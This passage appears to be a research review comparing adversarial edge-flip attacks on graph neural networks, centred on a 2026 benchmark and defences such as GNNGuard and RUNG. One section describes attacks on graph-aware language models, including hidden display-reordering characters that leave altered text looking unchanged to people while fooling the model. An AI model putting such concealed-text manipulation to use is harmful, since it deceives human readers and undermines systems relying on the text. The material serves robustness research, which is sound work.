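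Nettack's settings also vary. DeepRobust's example lets it change both edges and features, with a budget of five, while GreatX changes only edges by default. The 2025 comparison restricted Nettack to edges, as Li and colleagues had done. This restriction is fairer to structure attacks, but it makes the "Nettack" in recent tables usually weaker than the attack Zügner and colleagues published.

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* reports using DeepRobust for all its baselines, including SGA, which is not in the introduction's list. It keeps the default settings for anything it does not specify. Default settings make a study easier to reproduce, but they may suit one attack better than another.

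### Nettack against language models

Researchers also use Nettack to test systems other than ordinary GNNs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two language models that take graphs as input. Both keep the language model's weights fixed and train a small network, called a projector, to convert graph information into a form the model can use.

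LLaGA lists a node's neighbours, and their neighbours, in a sequence of fixed length, adding placeholders if a node has too few neighbours. GraphPrompter instead runs a GNN on the graph and gives the language model the result along with the node's text.

Olatunji and colleagues used Nettack, a targeted attack, as a global test by running it on one node after another and measuring accuracy over many nodes. They changed 10% of the edges, and in the poisoning tests they retrained LLaGA's projector on the altered graph. The table shows the share of nodes that LLaGA classified correctly.

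| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Nettack, poisoning | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Nettack, evasion | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Metattack, poisoning | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Metattack, evasion | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Nettack's flips clearly transferred to LLaGA in the evasion tests, especially on Cora. Retraining the projector restored most of the lost accuracy, whereas a GCN remained easy to attack after retraining in the original Nettack experiments. GraphPrompter was about as robust as LLaGA on Pubmed, where its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.81 under evasion and to 0.88 under poisoning.

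These figures don't measure how well Nettack works against a single chosen node. If the 10% limit applies to the whole graph, it allows about 540 flips across Cora's 2,708 papers, or one for every five, whereas Nettack's original budget was about six flips for one typical paper. Metattack is a global attack, so its lead is unsurprising.

Olatunji and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for LLaGA. It replaces the placeholders in a node's sequence with well-connected nodes from elsewhere in the graph. In the evasion tests, the strongest version reduced accuracy further than Nettack did on all three graphs, to 0.30 on Cora, 0.24 on Citeseer and 0.76 on Pubmed.

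Nettack's word changes could not be used here, because the language models take text as input instead of lists of word indicators. The researchers instead inserted hidden characters that change the order in which a computer displays text, so the altered text looked the same to a human reader. This alone reduced LLaGA's accuracy on Citeseer to 0.20 in the evasion test. Testing a system like LLaGA with a standard edge attack such as Nettack can therefore miss its most serious weaknesses.

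## Which attack does best when all are tested in the same way?

On homophilic graphs, Nettack does best and FGA comes second. On heterophilic graphs, FGA does best and Nettack does worse than a baseline that picks edges partly at random. These results come from a May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which tested six attacks and that baseline under one procedure. Many of the gaps between attacks are small, and the choice of target nodes can matter as much as the choice of attack.

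### The procedure

The benchmark uses three homophilic citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), two heterophilic graphs (Squirrel and Chameleon) and one much larger citation graph, OGB-arXiv. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages, with an edge wherever two pages link to each other.

On each of the five smaller graphs, the test runs as follows:

1. Divide the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
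2. For each split, train the victim model with every combination of settings on a list, and keep the combination with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. Tune the surrogates in the same way.
3. Train the chosen model three times per split.
4. Pick 50 test nodes that the model classifies correctly: the 10 with the most links, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest margin, and 10 at random.
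5. Attack each target separately, with budgets from one to five flips.
6. Record whether the model misclassifies the target with its old weights (evasion) and after retraining on the altered graph (poisoning).

Each success rate is an average over 750 attacks. Of the 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were used to choose settings, and a GCN alone had 2,187 combinations of settings. The tuned GCN could have up to four layers, so it was not always the two-layer model that Nettack and FGA were designed against.

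The undefended victims were four GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA). Every attack except SGA used a GCN as its surrogate, whatever the victim was, because a real attacker may not know the victim's design. SGA used its usual linear model.

Four of the five researchers behind the benchmark also created GOttack, one of the six attacks tested. GOttack did not do best on either kind of graph, which is some reassurance that the test was fair. The researchers say they did not intend the benchmark to rank attacks.

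### Homophilic graphs

The table shows how each of the seven attacks ranks on average against undefended models, across all budgets and both evasion and poisoning. The averages come from the ranks in the benchmark's detailed tables. L1D-RND is the simple baseline.

| Attack | Homophilic graphs | Heterophilic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| FGA | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| GOttack | 3.4 | 5.9 |
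| PR-BCD | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| SGA | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| PGD | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| L1D-RND | 6.3 | 3.1 |

With two or more flips, Nettack had the highest evasion rate in 36 of 48 tests on the homophilic graphs. With a single flip, no attack was clearly best. PR-BCD led in 4 of the 12 tests, and other attacks led in the rest.

Against a retrained GCN, most of the attacks performed very similarly, which their ranks do not show. The table gives the percentage of targets that the GCN misclassified after one flip and after five.

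| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 / 63.1 | 36.4 / 63.3 | 34.1 / 58.4 |
| FGA | 30.0 / 65.1 | 31.9 / 63.7 | 35.3 / 58.0 |
| GOttack | 33.3 / 63.2 | 34.3 / 62.0 | 35.6 / 59.2 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 / 63.7 | 34.3 / 63.7 | 29.6 / 54.4 |
| SGA | 29.3 / 63.7 | 25.2 / 60.3 | 34.1 / 54.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 / 58.5 | 30.8 / 57.7 | 33.6 / 45.5 |
| L1D-RND | 15.5 / 34.7 | 16.3 / 42.9 | 9.7 / 23.2 |

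With five flips on Cora, Nettack ranked fifth, but the top five attacks were within two points of each other. The standard deviation between runs was three to five points, so their order means very little.

Nettack's high average rank comes mainly from its results against models other than the GCN. With three flips on Cora and fixed weights, Nettack and FGA misled a GCN about equally often, on 56.8% and 55.7% of targets. Against GraphSAGE, Nettack still succeeded on 55.6%, while FGA dropped to 39.2%. PR-BCD also did well against GCNs but worse against other models. Gradient attacks may rely too much on details of their GCN surrogate, which is the overfitting problem that momentum is supposed to reduce. Ngo and colleagues did not test that explanation.

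FGA clearly beat Nettack against a GCN in the 2018 tests by Chen and colleagues. Here it no longer has a clear lead, and Nettack does better against other GNNs.

### Heterophilic graphs

The order changes completely on Squirrel and Chameleon. The table shows evasion rates against a GCN, again after one flip and after five.

| Attack | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 69.9 / 73.1 | 58.0 / 73.5 |
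| FGA | 62.4 / 71.6 | 62.4 / 61.1 |
| SGA | 52.0 / 66.8 | 45.5 / 55.3 |
| PGD | 47.7 / 64.8 | 44.0 / 59.5 |
| L1D-RND | 24.9 / 71.5 | 21.9 / 66.5 |
| GOttack | 13.3 / 13.6 | 23.5 / 22.8 |
| Nettack | 1.9 / 2.1 | 3.1 / 6.3 |

With one edge flip on Squirrel, FGA succeeded on 62.4% of the targets and Nettack on 1.87%. PR-BCD was stronger than FGA against the GCN, but FGA came first overall because it did better against GraphSAGE and GIN.

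Ngo and colleagues give Nettack an average rank of 5.48 on heterophilic graphs and call it the second worst attack. In their detailed tables, however, Nettack came last in 49 of the 50 comparisons on undefended models, for an average rank of 7.0. The average rank they report for FGA, 1.92, is close to the one calculated from the tables.

They do not explain why Nettack fails so badly, but the results narrow down the possibilities:

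- Extra flips hardly helped. On Squirrel, five Nettack flips did no more damage than one, while five partly random flips misled 71.5% of targets. Nettack was therefore picking flips that were almost harmless, which is worse than picking at random.
- Nettack also came last against GraphSAGE and GIN, so the cause is not a peculiarity of the GCN victims.
- GOttack came second to last. It shortlists edges differently from Nettack but then scores them by a surrogate loss in the same way.
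- SGA did reasonably well with a linear surrogate, so a linear model is not enough to cause the failure.

Nettack may do far worse than L1D-RND on Squirrel and Chameleon because it links its targets to the wrong kind of node. On homophilic graphs, Nettack tends to choose nodes with few links, while L1D-RND chooses well-connected ones. If hubs are the harmful neighbours on Squirrel and Chameleon, Nettack's preference would make it less effective there. Comparing the link counts of the nodes each attack chose would test this, but the benchmark does not report them. A fault in the scoring code is also possible, and it could affect GOttack too if the two attacks share that code.

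It is also odd that one flip did so much, because pages in Squirrel have at least 40 links on average, compared with about four for papers in Cora, so one new neighbour should be badly diluted. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. The first is that the victims' predictions had low confidence. As *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* points out, models like the GCN usually perform poorly on heterophilic graphs, and models built for such graphs combine neighbours' information in other ways. The benchmark's undefended victims were all general-purpose GNNs. The second is that the tuning could have chosen a GCN that takes the maximum over neighbours instead of a sum or mean, in which case a single extreme neighbour would not be diluted.

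Later flips added less on heterophilic graphs than on homophilic ones. Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended victims, one flip misled 34.0% of targets on heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on homophilic ones, while five flips misled 46.9% and 52.2%, respectively.

### Evasion or poisoning?

Attacks usually succeeded slightly more often when the model was retrained on the altered graph. With one flip, Nettack's average success rate on the homophilic graphs was 27.8% without retraining (evasion) and 32.5% with it (poisoning). The rate rose most on Citeseer, from 26.1% to 34.8%, and fell slightly on Pubmed, from 31.0% to 30.1%. Zügner and colleagues warned that retraining can restore the correct prediction. It evidently does so for some targets, but on average it causes at least as many new errors as it corrects.

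In Ngo and colleagues' averages for one flip, defended models misclassified more often under poisoning than under evasion in 36 of 41 combinations of a defence and a graph, less often in three and equally often in two. Most of these results contradict their statement that defended models resist poisoning better than evasion.

Some of these extra errors may have nothing to do with the attack. Ten of the 50 targets are ones the old model only just got right, and a retrained model could misclassify some of them even on a clean graph.

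The results for Nettack on Squirrel suggest how large this effect might be. Against RUNG, a defence that discounts edges between nodes with very different features, Nettack misled 0.3% of targets under evasion and 6.5% under poisoning. An attack that barely affects the fixed model is unlikely to become twenty times as strong when the model is retrained. Retraining each model on the clean graph and counting the errors would measure the effect, but the benchmark includes no such control.

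### A baseline that needs no model

Ngo and colleagues designed L1D-RND as a check on whether the complicated attacks justify their cost. It trains no surrogate, computes no gradient and uses no labels. For each flip, it chooses at random between adding and deleting:

- To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links.
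- To delete a link, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours and gives each an influence score. The score is the L1 norm (the total of the absolute values) of the features of that neighbour and the nodes linked to it. It then removes the link to the highest scorer.

On Cora, where features record which words a paper contains, the score is roughly the number of words in a neighbour and in that neighbour's own neighbours. The sampling stops the attack from connecting every target to the same hub.

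Linking the target to a hub works badly against ordinary GNNs on homophilic graphs, probably because the GCN formula gives high-degree neighbours less weight. If a target has d̃ = 5 once the new link is in place, a new neighbour with d̃ = 2 gets a weight of about 0.32 in one round of mixing, while a hub with d̃ = 100 gets about 0.04.

The baseline was surprisingly strong against some defended models. Ngo and colleagues count it as the best attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests on homophilic graphs. Those totals cover only three of the nine defended models in the benchmark.

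L1D-RND's results varied widely from one defence to another. GRAND trains a model to give consistent predictions across randomly altered versions of the graph. With two flips on Cora, L1D-RND misled GRAND on 63.5% of targets, compared with 30.0% for Nettack and 14.4% for FGA. It was the best attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 tests, but it came last in every test against ElasticGNN, RobustGCN and the Jaccard filter.

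The paper that introduced the attack offers two hypotheses for its successes. Links to hubs may disturb the mixing of information more than expected, and defences may prepare for sophisticated attacks and miss crude ones. An experiment that tested parts of the method separately supports the hypothesis about hubs. A version that only adds links often beat the full attack, and the add-only and delete-only versions both usually beat random flips. The full attack beat random flips in 84% of settings, by 5.2 points on average. No comparable experiment tests the hypothesis about defences.

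The single-flip results are also unstable. On Squirrel, the baseline averaged 24.9% against a GCN, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so it must have done very well in some runs and had almost no effect in others.

### Defended models

The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one flip under evasion, averaged over all seven attacks. The top row gives the same average for an undefended GCN. A dash marks a result that is missing because of computing limits or a software error.

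| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | – | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
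| Jaccard filter | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

GNNGuard was the strongest defence on homophilic graphs. Even with five flips, the attacks succeeded against it on only 17.6% of targets on average, compared with 33.2% for RUNG. Several other defences barely improved on an ordinary GCN.

GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon is misleading because its filter removed every edge, as most linked nodes in a heterophilic graph are dissimilar. Edge flips cannot affect a model that ignores edges, but such a model also gains nothing from the graph. The success rate does not measure any accuracy GNNGuard lost this way, since every target is correctly classified before the attack. On Squirrel, its error rate under most attacks was identical after one flip and after five, which suggests that the flips had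 no effect there either.

These ties distort the rankings. When all seven attacks scored zero, the benchmark still gave them different ranks, apparently in the order the table lists them. L1D-RND is listed first and FGA second, so their average ranks look better than they should. Without the GNNGuard results, FGA still has the best average rank on defended heterophilic graphs, and Nettack has the worst.

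RUNG did best on heterophilic graphs under evasion, where most attacks succeeded on about 2% of targets. Under poisoning, the average attack success rate against it rose to 13.6% on Squirrel and 12.3% on Chameleon. RUNG also took over an hour to train on Pubmed, compared with about four seconds for GNNGuard. NoisyGNN made attacks more successful on both heterophilic graphs. Its good average on Pubmed looks more like the result of a failed run than a successful defence, because FGA and PGD scored exactly zero there at every budget, while L1D-RND misled it on 31% of targets with one flip.

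Across eight of the defences on homophilic graphs, Nettack was still the strongest attack, with an average rank of 2.1, ahead of GOttack at 3.8. FGA ranked first against ElasticGNN but second to last against GARNET, so the paper's claim that it performs poorly against all defended models is too strong.

These figures apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed around each defence's weaknesses. As the one exception, they also ran PR-BCD directly on two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found only marginal differences. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured much larger losses with attacks tailored to each defence, including GNNGuard. GNNGuard's low error rates here are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

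### How the choice of targets changes the result

Nodes with many links were hard to attack. On the homophilic graphs, the attacks misled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets under poisoning. Under evasion, the average success rate of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended models fell steeply as the target's number of links increased.

| Links at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
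|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The fall is not perfectly smooth, and the figures for ten or more links vary widely between runs. The general pattern matches what we would expect from the weights in a GCN. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* derives it formally for a one-layer GCN, assuming that most neighbours share the target's class and that each new link adds the same amount of noise. Attacks that change features also succeeded far more often on low-degree targets (94.9%) than on high-degree ones (11.9%).

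Most earlier studies chose targets by margin or at random, so they included few hubs. When Ngo and colleagues added degree to the selection rule, success rates fell by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on Pubmed. It was 26 points for PR-BCD with three flips against a GCN on Pubmed. They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree make attacks look stronger and GNNs look more fragile than they are.

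That conclusion depends on the budget. The benchmark allows at most five flips, however many links the target has. The original Nettack and FGA tests allowed far more on well-connected nodes, and both attacks caused many of them to be misclassified. Well-connected nodes are safe from a few changes, but an attacker who can make many may still succeed.

The benchmark's own targets are not typical nodes either. Cora has about 2,170 test nodes in each split, and the ten with the most links make up less than half a per cent of them but a fifth of the targets. The new rule shows extreme cases better, but it does not estimate how many nodes in a graph are vulnerable.

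### The effect of tuning the victim

Many studies attack a model with fixed settings, but anyone deploying a GNN would normally tune it first. Ngo and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions and found differences in misclassification rate from −16.4 to +19.1 points, with an average absolute difference of 5.2 points. The largest consistent change was for SGA against GIN under poisoning, averaging 15.3 points across budgets.

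Tuning generally made the victim models easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but it made some harder to fool on Pubmed, especially GraphSAGE. Tuning also changed the ranking of the attacks. Against GIN and GraphSAGE, it cut the baseline's success rate by about 9 points and lowered its rank by almost three places. Several of the gaps reported in the papers that introduced these attacks are smaller than that 9-point drop.

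The benchmark did not vary how a model's initial weights are set, although other work has found that this affects robustness. Including different initialization methods in a full search would have roughly doubled the number of training runs.

### Large graphs

OGB-arXiv has 169,343 papers and about 1.2 million citations. Ngo and colleagues set a limit of 120 hours, and only SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND finished the full test in that time. The test used a single split and two victim models, GCN and GraphSAGE. SGA had the highest success rate at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning. Under evasion with five flips, it misled the GCN on 58.7% of targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 36.7% for L1D-RND.

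The time needed for one flip on one target, leaving out the training of the surrogate, shows why the others failed:

| Attack | Pubmed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | under 0.01 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| FGA | 0.28 seconds | out of memory |
| SGA | 0.33 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| PR-BCD | 3.4 seconds | 13 seconds |
| GOttack | 2.9 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Nettack | 8.0 seconds | 21 minutes |
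| PGD | 158 seconds | out of memory |

FGA ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv because the code stores the full adjacency matrix, zeros included, which takes over 100 gigabytes for this graph. The paper's conclusion still describes FGA as a scalable option, which is true up to the size of Pubmed, where FGA was about 30 times faster than Nettack. A direct version that computed gradients only for the target's row of the matrix might run on OGB-arXiv, but the benchmark did not test one.

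### The attacks left out

The benchmark does not include MGA, NAG-R or AGSOA, so it cannot show whether momentum, the Nesterov step or averaging improves on FGA when everything else is equal. Chen and Zhou's 2024 tests cover all three attacks, but with different targets, victim models and limits on the changes, so the two sets of results cannot be combined into one ranking.

In *Information Entropy-Driven Black-box Transferable Adversarial Attack Method for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared their own attack with six others on four citation graphs, but they also left out Nettack, FGA and FGA's successors. PGD, which they did include, worked well with full access to the victim but poorly when its flips had to transfer from a surrogate. They attribute the poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate, which would also help to explain PGD's low rank on the benchmark's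 homophilic graphs.
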